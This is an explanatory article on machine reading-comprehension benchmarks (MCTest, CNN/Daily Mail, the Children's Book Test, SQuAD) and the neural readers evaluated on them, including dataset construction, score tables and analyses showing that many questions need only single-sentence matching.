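# Reading-comprehension benchmarks and neural readers: CNN/Daily Mail, SQuAD and what their scores show

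## What is a reading-comprehension test for a machine?

Machine reading comprehension is a task in which a computer program receives a text and answers questions about it. Researchers use it to test language understanding, much as schools test children, and it is also useful in search engines and assistants that return an answer instead of a list of pages. Work on it goes back to the 1970s but stayed small until 2015, when researchers began to build very large sets of questions and train neural networks on them. The best-known sets are the CNN/Daily Mail questions, which come from news articles and their summaries, and the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD), which comes from Wikipedia. By October 2018, the best program's SQuAD score was higher than Stanford's estimate of human performance. A high score does not show that a program understands what it reads, and researchers questioned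 almost from the start whether these programs did.

Each item in a reading-comprehension test consists of a passage, a question and an answer, which Chen, Bolton and Manning (2016) write as the triple $(p, q, a)$ in *A Thorough Examination of the CNN/Daily Mail Reading Comprehension Task*. The test gives the system the passage and the question, and the system is a function $F$ that returns an answer, $a = F(p, q)$. In open-domain question answering, by contrast, the system must first find the relevant text itself.

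### Four answer formats

The form of $a$ strongly affects which questions a test can include and how a computer can mark the test. The passage below condenses a school exercise about the Library of Congress that Hirschman, Light and colleagues reprinted in *Deep Read* (1999).

> The Library of Congress burned down in 1814, during a war with the British. The next year people began to rebuild it. Thomas Jefferson helped by giving it 6,457 of his books.

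| Format | Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Cloze | In 1814 fire destroyed the ____. | Library of Congress |
| Multiple choice | Why did the library need Jefferson's books? (A) It had lost its own. (B) The British had asked for them. (C) Readers disliked the old ones. (D) The war had made books cheap. | A |
| Span | Who gave books to the new library? | Thomas Jefferson (words 23 to 24) |
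| Free text | In what year did the rebuilding begin? | 1815 |

A cloze question is a sentence with one word or name removed, which the system must restore. A program can generate thousands of these questions from existing text, and they are easy to mark. Multiple-choice questions are just as easy to mark and allow answers that do not appear in the passage. However, random guessing among four options scores 25%, and people who type a question into a search engine do not supply possible answers.

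A span is a run of consecutive words in the passage, identified by the positions of its first and last words. In extractive question answering, the system answers by selecting a span and writes no new text. It gets no list of options, so in principle it could choose any of the 528 spans in this 32-word passage. A free-text system can give an answer that is not in the passage, such as "1815", where an extractive system could offer only "the next year". Free-text answers are harder to mark because a correct answer can be worded in many ways.

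*Neural Machine Reading Comprehension* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) ranked the four formats by how easy they are to build and mark, how much understanding they demand, how flexible the answers are and how close they come to real use. Cloze questions were the easiest to build and the weakest test of understanding, while free-text questions were among the hardest to build and the most demanding. Spans fell in between, which the survey gives as a reason for their popularity. The ranking rests on the surveyors' judgement, not measurement, but *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) supports part of it by also giving ease of marking as an advantage of spans over free text.

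### Tests before 2015

The best-known early system was QUALM, which Wendy Lehnert built in the 1970s. It answered questions about stories using hand-coded descriptions of everyday situations, and it never grew beyond a small domain. Little work followed until Hirschman and colleagues at the MITRE Corporation decided to use existing tests. They bought printed remedial reading material for American grades 3 to 6. It consisted of short simulated news stories, each with five questions beginning with who, what, when, where and why. Later papers report 600 questions, but Riloff and Thelen, in *A Rule-based Question Answering System for Reading Comprehension Tests* (2000), counted 115 stories, 55 for development and 60 for testing, which would make 575 questions.

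The MITRE system, Deep Read, picked the sentence most likely to contain the answer rather than producing the answer itself. It turned the question and every sentence into unordered sets of words, then chose the sentence that shared the most words with the question.

For the passage above, the question "Who gave books to the new library?" shares two words with the first sentence ("the" and "library", ignoring capitals), two with the second ("the" and "to") and only one, "books", with the third, which holds the answer. Deep Read included extra steps to fix this kind of failure. A stemmer reduces words to their base forms, so "gave" matches "giving" and the third sentence has two matches. A name tagger then marks "Thomas Jefferson" as a person, and the program adds the same mark to the question because a who-question normally calls for a person. This gives the third sentence a third match, so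 the program selects it.

Word overlap alone found an acceptable sentence for 28% of the 300 test questions. The best combination of additions, which included hand-tagged names and pronoun references, raised this to 36%. Picking a sentence at random would have succeeded 4 to 5% of the time. The highest possible score was 89%, because the annotator found no single sentence that properly answered any of the remaining questions.

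Riloff and Thelen reached 40% on the same stories without hand tagging. Their program, Quarc, had a separate list of rules for each kind of question, and each rule awarded points to sentences. For the question about the gift of books, the Jefferson sentence would get 19 points: 6 for the shared verb, 3 for "books", 6 for containing a person's name and 4 for mentioning a human being. The sentence about the fire would get 3. Riloff and Thelen acknowledged that the point values came from intuition and were "not well justified". The rules did best on when-questions (55%) and worst on what- and why-questions (28% each), where no simple type of word indicates the answer.

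With *MCTest*, Richardson, Burges and Renshaw (2013) of Microsoft Research tried to make a larger and harder test at low cost. They paid online workers to write 660 short stories, each with four multiple-choice questions. The stories had to be fiction, so that nobody could find the answers in an encyclopedia, and to use only words that a seven-year-old is likely to know. At least two questions per story had to require more than one sentence to answer. In one story, a turtle named James takes pudding from a grocery shelf, orders fifteen bags of fries and goes home without paying; one question is what he did after he ordered the fries.

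The stories come in two sets, of 160 and 500, each split three ways. The larger set has 300 stories for training, 50 for development and 150 for testing. A program learns from the training set, and its designers compare different versions on the development set. They save the test set for the final score, because a program that has already been trained on the test questions could do well from memory, and designers who check the test score too often will end up fitting their system to it. With a hidden test set, the organisers keep the answers private and run other people's systems on it themselves.

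People who took the finished tests answered about 97% of the questions correctly. For comparison, Richardson and colleagues wrote a program that uses no grammar. It combines the words of the question with those of each proposed answer, slides a window of that many words along the story, and finds the place with the most matches, giving rarer words more weight. It then subtracts a penalty if the question words are far from the answer words. The program scored 56.67% on the larger test set, or 59.93% under the revised scoring and weighting on the dataset's results page, *Machine Comprehension Test (MCTest)*.

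### Why hand-designed features won on small data

The systems that improved on this figure in 2015 were nearly all of one kind. Their designers decided in advance which properties of a candidate answer might matter, and wrote code to compute each one as a number, a feature. One feature might count the words that a story sentence shares with the question. Others came from separate language tools, among them parsers, which work out the grammatical structure of a sentence, and coreference systems, which work out whom "she" refers to. A learning algorithm then set a weight for each feature. In the form that Chen and colleagues give, it looks for weights $\theta$ such that

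$$\theta^{\top} \varphi(p, q, a) > \theta^{\top} \varphi(p, q, e)$$

for the correct answer $a$ and every wrong candidate $e$. The features $\varphi$ are human work. The algorithm learns only $\theta$.

This division of labour makes sense when examples are scarce. The training part of the larger MCTest set has 1,200 questions. That may be enough for a system to learn how much weight to give a shared verb if a person has already defined that feature, but it is very little for learning to recognise verbs in the first place. The best feature-based system, by Hai Wang and colleagues, used grammar, coreference and descriptions of who did what to whom, and reached 69.94%.

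Builders of such systems knew the drawbacks. The features took a lot of work, training could not improve them, and each parser mistake carried over into the answer.

Neural networks, which learn their own features, did badly on MCTest. In *Attention-Based Convolutional Neural Network for Machine Comprehension*, Yin, Ebert and Schütze (2016) tested the Attentive Reader, which DeepMind researchers had built for the CNN/Daily Mail questions. It scored 41.9% on the larger MCTest set, well below the sliding window. Their own network, which they believed was the first deep one built for MCTest, scored 52.9%.

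The usual explanation is that the Attentive Reader has hundreds of thousands of adjustable numbers, far more than 1,200 questions can determine. But the experiment does not isolate that cause. Yin and colleagues also pointed out that the Attentive Reader's design suits answers that are single names, while MCTest answers are often whole clauses.

Better evidence comes from the one network that did succeed, described in *A Parallel-Hierarchical Model for Machine Comprehension on Sparse Data* (Trischler, Ye and colleagues, 2016). This deliberately simple network reached 71.00% on MCTest, about a point above the best feature-based system. Networks normally start from random values, but Trischler and colleagues set this one up to compute a crude word-matching score before any training, which alone was good for more than 50%. Without that start, training on the small dataset did not converge. Even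 this network therefore depended heavily on a hand-picked rule of thumb, and Trischler and colleagues concluded that MCTest was too simple, and almost certainly too small, for a system to learn real reasoning from it.

CNN/Daily Mail and SQuAD removed the shortage, the first with over a million questions and the second with over 100,000.

### The parts of a neural reader

A neural reader is a neural network that takes a passage and a question and scores possible answers in the passage. Like any neural network, it is a large formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, a program runs the network on small batches of questions with known answers. After each batch, the program shifts every parameter slightly to make the correct answers more probable. The readers of 2015 to 2017 share a few components.

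The network represents each word as a **word vector**, a list of typically 50 to 300 numbers. Words that occur in similar contexts, such as "gave" and "donated", get similar vectors, so the network can match them without a stemmer or a thesaurus. Researchers usually took ready-made vectors from programs that had processed huge amounts of ordinary text. The vectors in Trischler's network came from 100 billion words of news.

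**The recurrent network.** A word vector is the same wherever the word occurs. To take account of context, a recurrent network goes through the text one word at a time and updates a running summary. The usual variety is the LSTM (long short-term memory), which keeps a memory $c_t$ and revises it at each word $t$:

$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t$$

Here $g_t$ is new content computed from the current word and the summary so far, and $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The gates $f_t$ and $i_t$ hold values between 0 and 1 that set how much old memory to keep and how much new content to add. The network also computes the gates, using learned parameters. A bidirectional LSTM reads the text once in each direction and joins the two results, so the vector $h_t$ for "giving" in the example reflects both "Jefferson" before it and "books" after it.

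**Softmax.** This function turns any list of scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$ into positive numbers that sum to one, which one can treat as probabilities:

$$\alpha_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become roughly 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

**Attention.** The passage may be hundreds of words long and only a few of them bear on the question. The network therefore compares a vector for the question with the vector $h_i$ of each passage word, which gives a score $s_i$ for each; softmax turns the scores into weights, and the network takes the weighted average

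$$o = \sum_i \alpha_i h_i$$

The result $o$ summarizes the passage, giving the most weight to the relevant words. Deep Read also compared the question with the text piece by piece, but it used matching rules written by people. In attention, the comparison has its own parameters, which are trained together with all the others.

From 2015 on, networks that learned how to pick an answer replaced systems that relied on hand-designed features, though answers were still extracted from the passage. The first system that Rajpurkar and colleagues built for SQuAD was of the older type, but it already answered with spans of text from the passage. It considered only spans that a parser had marked as grammatical units, so it could never exactly match the 22.7% of correct answers in the development set that were not such units. The neural readers that followed also answered with spans, but most didn't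 need a parser to propose them, because they could score every word of the passage as a possible first or last word of the answer.

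## How did news summaries become a million questions, and how much reading did they need?

MCTest was small because people had to write every question. In *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend*, Hermann, Kočiský and colleagues (2015) at Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford avoided that work by using text journalists had already written. The CNN and Daily Mail websites summarize each article in a few bullet points, usually in different words from the article. Deleting a name from a bullet point turns it into a cloze question, with the article as the passage and the deleted name as the answer. They applied this method to about 93,000 CNN articles and 220,000 Daily Mail articles.

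### From bullet point to cloze question

In March 2015 the BBC dropped Jeremy Clarkson, the host of the car programme *Top Gear*, after an attack on the producer Oisin Tymon. According to a bullet point in the Daily Mail data, Tymon would not press charges. A program turned that bullet point into a question in four steps.

1. It removed an entity (a person, place, organisation or other named thing) and left a gap: "Producer X will not press charges against Jeremy Clarkson, his lawyer says." The program removed one entity at a time, so a bullet point with two names could give two questions.
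2. It ran a coreference system to find different names for the same entity, such as "Jeremy Clarkson" and "Clarkson".
3. It replaced each name with a marker, in the article as well as the question. Clarkson became ent212, the BBC ent381 and Tymon ent193, which was now the correct answer.
4. It shuffled the markers every time it loaded the question, so Tymon could be ent193 on one pass through the training data and ent40 on the next.

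Hiding the names forces a system to use the article. For the Daily Mail question "The hi-tech bra that helps you beat breast X", a program that had only counted word sequences in the newspaper would answer "cancer" regardless of the article, because so many Daily Mail headlines are about beating cancer. Anyone who followed the news that month could likewise name the producer in the Clarkson question, but the news would not help them identify ent193. Shuffling the labels matters too, because if Clarkson were ent212 in every article, a network could gradually learn facts about ent212 and use them instead of the passage.

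The method produced 380,298 training questions from CNN and 879,450 from the Daily Mail. The 3,198 CNN test questions and 53,182 Daily Mail test questions come from articles published in April 2015, which the training data does not cover. Hermann and colleagues excluded articles of more than 2,000 words and questions whose answer did not appear in the article. An average passage has about 800 words and 26 entities, any of which could be the answer. The researchers wrote that, with the names hidden, performance on these questions "truly measures reading comprehension capability".

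### The Deep LSTM, Attentive and Impatient Readers

The DeepMind group trained three networks on the questions. Each one condenses the passage and the question into a single vector $g$, then gives every word $a$ in its vocabulary a probability:

$$P(a \mid p, q) \propto \exp(W_a \cdot g)$$

Here $W_a$ is a learned vector for the word, and $\propto$ means that the formula omits the final division in softmax. The markers are ordinary words in this vocabulary, so the network has to learn that only markers can be answers. The three networks differ in how they compute $g$.

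The Deep LSTM Reader joins the question, a separator and the passage into one long text, processes it word by word through a stack of LSTM layers, and takes $g$ from the final output. Because $g$ has a fixed size, the network has to retain any information needed from the start of the passage through hundreds of updates.

The Attentive Reader avoids this bottleneck with attention. One bidirectional LSTM turns the question into a vector $u$, and another produces a vector $h_i$ for each passage word in its context. The network then computes

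$$m_i = \tanh(W_1 h_i + W_2 u), \qquad \alpha_i = \mathrm{softmax}_i(w^{\top} m_i)$$

$$o = \sum_i \alpha_i h_i, \qquad g = \tanh(W_3 o + W_4 u)$$

The function $\tanh$ maps each number into the range from −1 to 1, and training sets $w$ and all the matrices $W$. The first line combines each passage word with the question to compute the word's attention weight, and the second combines the summary $o$ with the question again. For the Clarkson question, a well-trained network would put most of its weight near "producer ent193", and $g$ would be close to the vector for ent193.

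The Impatient Reader recomputes the passage summary after every word of the question. If $y_j$ is the vector for question word $j$, then

$$m_{ij} = \tanh(V_1 h_i + V_2 o_{j-1} + V_3 y_j), \qquad o_j = \sum_i \alpha_{ij} h_i + \tanh(V_4 o_{j-1})$$

where the weights $\alpha_{ij}$ come from $m_{ij}$ by softmax, as before. Each new summary therefore depends on the previous one. When Hermann and colleagues plotted these weights for sample questions, the attention was almost arbitrary at first and settled on the right marker only after the network had processed much of the question.

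For comparison they also tested several methods without neural networks. The table gives the percentage of test questions that each system answered correctly.

| System | CNN | Daily Mail |
|---|---|---|
| Most frequent entity in the passage | 33.2 | 25.5 |
| Most frequent entity that is not in the question | 39.3 | 32.8 |
| Frame-semantic parser | 40.2 | 35.5 |
| Word distance | 50.9 | 55.5 |
| Deep LSTM Reader | 57.0 | 62.2 |
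| Attentive Reader with equal weights on all words | 39.4 | 34.4 |
| Attentive Reader | 63.0 | 69.0 |
| Impatient Reader | 63.8 | 68.0 |

A frame-semantic parser identifies who did what to whom. If the question has "X loves Suse" and the passage has "Kim loves Suse", the system answers "Kim". If this rule and four looser ones all fail, the system picks the most frequent entity that is not in the question. On CNN, the full system scored less than a point higher than this fallback alone, partly because the parser missed many relations in the clipped language of the bullet points.

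The word-distance method uses no grammar. It aligns the gap in the question with a candidate answer in the passage, then adds up how far each question word is from its nearest match in the passage. One question asks whose manager, Scooter Brown, is friends with Tom Hanks. The article describes Hanks as good friends with "Scooter Brown, manager for Carly Rae Jepson", so the words line up almost perfectly, although the parser found neither the friendship nor the management relationship.

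The version with equal weights is an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a model and measures how much worse it performs. Without attention, the Attentive Reader lost more than 23 points on CNN and did no better than choosing a frequent name. The evidence for rereading is much weaker. The Impatient Reader scored 0.8 points higher than the Attentive Reader on CNN, a difference that could be chance on a test of 3,198 questions, and a point lower on the much larger Daily Mail test.

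### The Children's Book Test

Cloze questions can also be made without summaries. In *The Goldilocks Principle*, Hill, Bordes and colleagues (2015) made them from runs of 21 consecutive sentences in out-of-copyright children's books. The first 20 sentences are the passage, and the system must choose the word missing from the last one from ten candidates. This Children's Book Test has 669,343 training questions from 98 books. Hill and colleagues left the names visible because they wanted systems to use background knowledge as well as the passage.

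In one passage, Mr. Baxter warns Esther, a new teacher, that Mr. Cropper objects to female teachers and will make trouble for her. Cropper then drives her home and is charming. The last sentence is "She thought that Mr. ____ had exaggerated matters a little." Either man's name fits the grammar, so a reader needs the story to know that the answer is Baxter.

Hill and colleagues at Facebook removed four kinds of word and asked 15 native speakers to answer a tenth of the test, some with the passage and some without it. They also tested LSTM language models, which predict words from the words around them, and memory networks, which store pieces of the passage and compare them with the question.

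| Reader | Names | Common nouns | Verbs | Prepositions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, last sentence only | 52.0 | 64.4 | 71.6 | 67.6 |
| People, with the passage | 81.6 | 81.6 | 82.8 | 70.8 |
| LSTM, last sentence only | 40.8 | 54.1 | 81.3 | 80.2 |
| LSTM, with the passage | 41.8 | 56.0 | 81.8 | 79.1 |
| Best memory network | 66.6 | 63.0 | 69.0 | 70.3 |

Reading the passage raised people's scores by almost 30 points when the missing word was a name, but by only about 3 when it was a preposition. A cloze test built from prepositions would therefore have barely measured reading of the passage. The LSTM scored well on verbs and prepositions, but the passage raised its score on names by only a point, so it made very little use of the other 20 sentences.

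The best memory network used a crude method. It stored the five words centred on each mention of a candidate answer and compared them with the five words centred on the gap. During training, it picked the window containing the correct answer that best matched the question, and learned to score it above the windows of other candidates. On the CNN questions this network reached 66.8%, three points above the Impatient Reader, which had access to the whole article. This was an early sign that answering the news questions required only a small part of the passage.

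Hill and colleagues also measured how much seeing the candidate words helps. When they replaced the ten candidates with markers, as in the news data, the network's score fell from 66.6% to 58.1% on names and from 69.0% to 47.4% on verbs. Hiding the words removes information that a system would otherwise use, but the remaining questions may still require little comprehension.

### The Attention Sum Reader

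The Attentive Reader uses attention to build a summary vector, then picks the vocabulary word that best fits it. *Text Understanding with the Attention Sum Reader Network* (Kadlec, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) shows how this can go wrong. Suppose a passage reports that people saw a UFO above the city in January and again in March, and the question asks when an observer spotted one. Both months deserve equal attention, but in one widely used set of word vectors, the word nearest the average of the two months' vectors is "February".

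Their Attention Sum Reader has no summary vector. It compares the question vector $u$ directly with each passage word and adds up the attention on every mention of a candidate:

$$\alpha_i = \mathrm{softmax}_i(h_i \cdot u), \qquad P(a \mid p, q) \propto \sum_{i \in I(a)} \alpha_i$$

where $I(a)$ is the set of positions at which $a$ occurs. If three mentions of ent193 have weights of 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10, their total of 0.45 beats a single mention of ent212 with a weight of 0.30. "February" can no longer win, because it has no position in the passage. As with any extractive system, the drawback is that the answer has to be in the passage.

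Adding up mentions also favours names that occur often. This usually helps on news articles, and on CNN the most frequent entity is the correct answer about a third of the time. But in one example it led the network to choose an entity with seven mentions, six of them near the word "film", over the correct one, which had three mentions, one of them near "film". Kadlec and colleagues found that accuracy dropped steeply as the correct answer became rarer in the passage than its competitors.

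A single Attention Sum Reader scored 69.5% on CNN and 73.9% on the Daily Mail. An ensemble, which averages the predictions of several separately trained copies, raised the CNN score to 75.4%. *Embracing data abundance* (2016), from the same group, traces a series of readers back to this design, including some that stack it in layers and others that compute attention from passage to question as well as from question to passage. The design's main lasting idea is that a network can answer by pointing to a position in the text, or to two positions if the answer is a span.

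This reader also improved greatly with more data. The same group trained it on about 14 million book questions, and its score on common nouns in the Children's Book Test rose from 63.4% to 80.8%, according to results collected in *Gated-Attention Readers for Text Comprehension* (Dhingra, Liu and colleagues, 2016). An ensemble scored 83.7%, above the 81.6% scored by Hill's native speakers. On names, the ensemble scored 78.4%, below the native speakers.

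### A stronger baseline and a simpler network

Chen and colleagues suspected that the early comparisons had made the news questions look harder than they were. The frame-semantic parser had been a weak baseline for the neural networks, so they built a better non-neural system with hand-designed features. For each candidate entity, it recorded, among other things, how often the entity occurred, where it first appeared, whether the one or two words on either side of it matched those beside the gap, and whether it had the same grammatical relation to a neighbouring word as the gap did.

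This classifier scored 67.9% on CNN, more than any single neural network that DeepMind or Facebook had reported. In an ablation on the development set, the full system scored 67.1%. Its score fell to 60.5% without matching neighbouring words and to 63.7% without the frequency count. Removing the grammatical feature lowered the score by only 1.5 points.

They then simplified the Attentive Reader. Their network computes attention with a bilinear term,

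$$\alpha_i = \mathrm{softmax}_i(u^{\top} W h_i)$$

in which the learned matrix $W$ sets how strongly each entry of the question vector should interact with each entry of the passage vector. In the original formula the network adds the question to the passage word before applying $\tanh$. Without the $\tanh$, the question would add the same amount to every word's score, and softmax would cancel it out. The question can therefore affect the attention only through the bending of that one function, whereas the bilinear term multiplies the two vectors directly.

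The new network also predicts the answer directly from the summary $o$, without combining it with the question again, and considers only entities that occur in the passage. It scored 72.7% on CNN and 76.0% on the Daily Mail. Renumbering the markers in order of appearance, so that the first entity in a passage is always number one, made training faster and raised the scores to 73.6% and 76.6%.

Of the three changes to the design, Chen and colleagues thought that only the bilinear term mattered. They may have overestimated its effect, because their network also started from ready-made word vectors. Kadlec and colleagues had deliberately trained without such vectors to keep their results comparable with DeepMind's. On a related dataset, Dhingra and colleagues replaced ready-made vectors with vectors trained on the dataset's own text, and their reader lost 5.5 points, the largest drop from any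 change they tried. Some of the ten-point improvement over the Attentive Reader probably came from the ready-made vectors.

### One hundred questions checked by hand

Chen and colleagues drew 100 questions at random from the CNN development set and sorted them by what a reader would need to do to answer them. If a question fitted several classes, they put it in the first that applied. The last two columns show how many questions each of their systems answered correctly.

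| Class | What the question requires | Questions | Classifier | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Finding the words beside the gap in the passage | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| Paraphrase | Recognising one sentence that has the same content in other words | 41 | 32 | 39 |
| Partial clue | Using a shared word or idea where no sentence fully matches | 19 | 14 | 17 |
| Multiple sentences | Combining information from more than one sentence | 2 | 1 | 1 |
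| Coreference error | Overcoming a wrong marker on a key entity | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| Ambiguous or hard | Answering where people could not do so with confidence | 17 | 2 | 1 |
| All | | 100 | 66 | 74 |

In one of the paraphrase questions, someone says he understands why a player will not take part in his tournament. In the article, the tournament's host says the player called personally to tell him he would not be there. The question and the article share no phrase, but a reader can answer from that one sentence.

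The last two classes are by-products of the way the program made the questions, and DeepMind's own error analysis has examples of both. In one article the coreference system failed to connect "Kate Middleton" with "The Duchess of Cambridge" and gave her two markers. The Attentive Reader chose one of them, and the answer key had the other. Another question asks where a car bomb went off near a police vehicle. The network chose the province, but the answer key had the city. A person who could see the real names might have guessed which one a headline writer would use, but the markers make that impossible.

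Of the 75 questions that a person could answer, 73 required reading only one sentence. This contradicts Hermann and colleagues, who had written that most of the questions required several. Hermann's group gave no count and made the remark while explaining why their parser did badly. Chen's group published the list of 100 questions with their labels. A sample of 100 is small, but if most questions really required several sentences, it would be extremely unlikely to contain only two that did.

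The network outperformed the classifier only on paraphrases and partial clues, where it answered 56 of 60 questions correctly against the classifier's 46. It had learned to recognise the same content in different words better than the classifier had. It answered 69 of the 73 single-sentence questions correctly, which left very little to gain from a more sophisticated reader.

The original claim that the task "truly measures reading comprehension capability" is too strong. Hiding the names stopped systems from relying on what they knew about famous people, as intended, but it left other shortcuts open. The questions mostly measure whether a system can find the one sentence that restates a bullet point and pick the right name from it. This is a real language skill, and recognising paraphrases had been hard for earlier programs, but it involves hardly any of the combining and inferring that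 people usually mean by comprehension. *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?* (2018) later tested CNN and other cloze data more harshly by withholding the question or the passage.

### Did scores stop at 75%?

Since 25 of the 100 questions were unanswerable or nearly so, Chen and colleagues expected no system to score much above 75%, apart from lucky guesses. Their own ensemble had already reached 77.6% on CNN, and later systems scored slightly higher.

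| System | CNN | Daily Mail |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, single network | 73.6 | 76.6 |
| BiDAF | 76.9 | 79.6 |
| Chen and colleagues, ensemble | 77.6 | 79.2 |
| Gated-Attention Reader | 77.9 | 80.9 |
| Gated-Attention Reader with coreference links | 78.6 | not reported |

BiDAF is better known for its results on SQuAD. The Gated-Attention Reader reads the passage several times, and between passes it multiplies each word's vector, entry by entry, by a summary of the question made for that word. In *Linguistic Knowledge as Memory for Recurrent Neural Networks*, Dhingra, Yang and colleagues (2017) added direct connections between mentions of the same entity, so that information could pass from one mention to the next without going through the words in between. These connections required no new information, because the markers already show which mentions refer to the same entity. The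 resulting score of 78.6% was a record at the time, and the researchers called the gain impressive because others had estimated that little further improvement was possible.

These scores are above 75%, but they fit the prediction fairly well. In the hand-checked sample, the network got 4 of the 25 bad questions right, and a reader with the same luck that answered the other 75 correctly would score 79%. Because the sample had only 100 questions, the true share of bad ones could plausibly be anywhere from about 17% to 34%. The estimate applies only to CNN, because the sample contained no Daily Mail questions.

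Progress on CNN slowed sharply near the predicted level. The best score rose by about ten points between the Impatient Reader in 2015 and Chen's single network in 2016, then by five more the following year. The last gain, from 77.9% to 78.6%, amounts to about 22 of the 3,198 test questions, which is no more than we would expect from chance in which questions were chosen.

Some later papers treated the estimate as a human score. *Building Large Machine Reading-Comprehension Datasets using Paragraph Vectors* (Soricut and Ding, 2016) put human-level performance on the news questions at around 75%, citing Chen's analysis. That would mean machines had overtaken people by 2016. But Chen's group had judged which questions people could answer and did not report giving the test to a separate group of people, so the 75% describes the quality of the questions and is not a measured human score.

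The same readers had much more room to improve on other tests. The Who Did What dataset takes the passage from one news article and the question from another about the same events, leaves names visible, and drops many of the questions that simple methods can answer. *Relation/Entity-Centric Reading Comprehension* (2020) reports that the Attentive Reader fell from 63% on CNN to 53% on this dataset, and Chen's network from 73% to 64%. Two people who answered a sample of 100 questions got 84% right. *RACE* (2017) reports that Chen's network scored only 43.3% on multiple-choice questions from school examinations, although 94.5% of the questions were valid. As with the Attentive Reader on MCTest, part of the drop may come from the form of the answers.

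The CNN questions may still be useful for comparing reader designs. In *Do Question Answering Modeling Improvements Hold Across Benchmarks?*, Liu, Lee and colleagues (2021) retrained 20 readers from 2016 to 2020 on 100,000 CNN questions and compared their rankings on CNN and SQuAD. The rank correlation was 0.82, so roughly nine out of ten pairs of readers were in the same order on both tests. The correlation was lower than for some other cloze sets, mainly because Document Reader, whose text preparation suits SQuAD, did badly on CNN.

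That agreement doesn't show that either test measures understanding. The same researchers built a test from random strings of words, in which the question was a scrambled copy of the words around the answer. It ranked readers that had no pretraining in much the same order as SQuAD did. A test can therefore identify the better of two such networks while measuring little more than their ability to match similar words.

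### From questions back to summaries

By the end of 2016, programs had little room left to improve on the news questions. Soricut and Ding wrote that the dataset had "fulfilled its mission" and was nearing retirement as a comprehension test. They also pointed out that it had found a second use in training programs to write summaries. Earlier collections for that purpose had only one sentence per summary, while the CNN and Daily Mail articles each came with several bullet points written by people.

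*Abstractive Text Summarization Using Sequence-to-Sequence RNNs and Beyond* (2016) describes a change to DeepMind's scripts that put the bullet points back together. Each article now came with its complete summary, which the system had to write instead of filling a gap in it. The new version had 286,817 pairs for training, 13,368 for validation and 11,487 for testing. The system in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (2017) scored 41.16 on it by ROUGE-1, a measure of how many single words a program's summary shares with the journalists' summary.

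## How was SQuAD built, and how are its answers marked?

A program had generated the CNN questions, and people could not confidently answer about a quarter of them. Rajpurkar and colleagues at Stanford instead paid people to write questions, as Richardson's group had done for MCTest. Their Stanford Question Answering Dataset, released in June 2016, has 107,785 questions, about 40 times as many as MCTest.

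### Collecting the questions

The passages are paragraphs from Wikipedia. To get high-quality articles, the Stanford group started from the 10,000 English articles with the highest PageRank, a score based on how many other pages link to an article and how high those pages' own scores are. They picked 536 of these at random, removed pictures and tables, and discarded paragraphs shorter than 500 characters. This left 23,215 paragraphs on subjects ranging from pop stars to abstract concepts.

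Next they hired crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online. Workers had to live in the United States or Canada and have completed at least 1,000 tasks, with 97% of their work accepted. They went through an article paragraph by paragraph, writing up to five questions about each one and highlighting the shortest piece of the paragraph that answered each question. They earned $9 an hour, so at the recommended pace of about four minutes a paragraph, the questions cost about $14,000 in wages, or 13 cents each.

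If a question repeats the passage's wording, a program can answer it by matching words, as Deep Read did. The instructions therefore told workers to use their own words, a reminder appeared with every paragraph, and the web page blocked copying and pasting. These measures worked only in part. One worker read that "Students thronged to Wittenberg to hear Luther speak" and kept most of that wording in the question "Who went to Wittenberg to hear Luther speak?"

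Each question in the development and test sets got two extra answers from other crowdworkers, while most training questions have only the original one. These crowdworkers saw the question and the paragraph and highlighted the shortest answer they could find, or left the answer blank if the paragraph did not contain one.

The Stanford group divided the data by article, so no test passage comes from an article in the training set. SQuAD 1.1, the standard version, has 87,599 training questions from 442 articles, 10,570 development questions from 48 and 9,533 test questions from 46. These figures come from *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018), which later added unanswerable questions to the dataset.

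SQuAD's test set is hidden. *CS224n Competition on The Stanford Question Answering Dataset with CodaLab* (Rajpurkar, Koo and Liang, 2017) explains that teams upload their program to a website called CodaLab and first run it there on the public development set. The organisers then rerun the program on the test questions and post the score on a public leaderboard.

### Why the answers are spans

Workers could highlight any run of words, or span, as the answer, and a system has to choose among all the spans in the passage. A typical SQuAD passage of 120 words contains 7,260 spans, many of them nearly identical. Random guessing is almost useless, but the answers are easy to mark. Rajpurkar (2017), in *The Stanford Question Answering Dataset*, added a practical reason for using spans. Search engines could often find a document containing the answer, but still had to pick out the few words that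 answered the question.

The format rules out any question whose answer is not written in the passage, such as one asking for a total that the reader has to add up. The Stanford group acknowledged that the format may also exclude the more interpretive questions in school examinations. Yes-or-no questions do not fit either, although the dataset contains a few. One worker asked whether Nikola Tesla graduated from university and gave the answer "no". The passage says that he "never graduated", so the worker apparently highlighted the "no" in a sentence about Tesla working "no Sundays or holidays excepted".

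Within these limits, SQuAD's answers vary much more than those in the CNN data, where every answer is a named entity. The Stanford group automatically sorted the development-set answers by type, using a parser and a name tagger.

| Type of answer | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Common noun phrase | property damage | 31.8% |
| Named entity other than a person or place | ABC Sports | 15.3% |
| Person | Thomas Coke | 12.9% |
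| Number other than a date | 12 | 10.9% |
| Date | 19 October 1512 | 8.9% |
| Verb phrase | returned to Earth | 5.5% |
| Place | Germany | 4.4% |
| Adjective phrase | second-largest | 3.9% |
| Clause | to avoid trivialization | 3.7% |
| Anything else | quietly | 2.7% |

Names make up about a third of the answers. Nearly half are neither names nor numbers, so a system cannot find them by looking for capital letters or digits.

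### What the questions require

The Stanford group took four questions from each of the 48 development articles and labelled these 192 by hand to see what kind of reading the questions call for. A question could have more than one label, so the percentages add up to more than 100%.

| Label | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | The question has "called" where the passage has "referred to as". | 33.3% |
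| World knowledge | The question asks about "governing bodies"; the passage names the European Parliament and the Council of the European Union. | 9.1% |
| Different grammar | The question asks which Shakespeare scholar is on the faculty; the passage has "Shakespeare scholar David Bevington" in a list of current faculty. | 64.1% |
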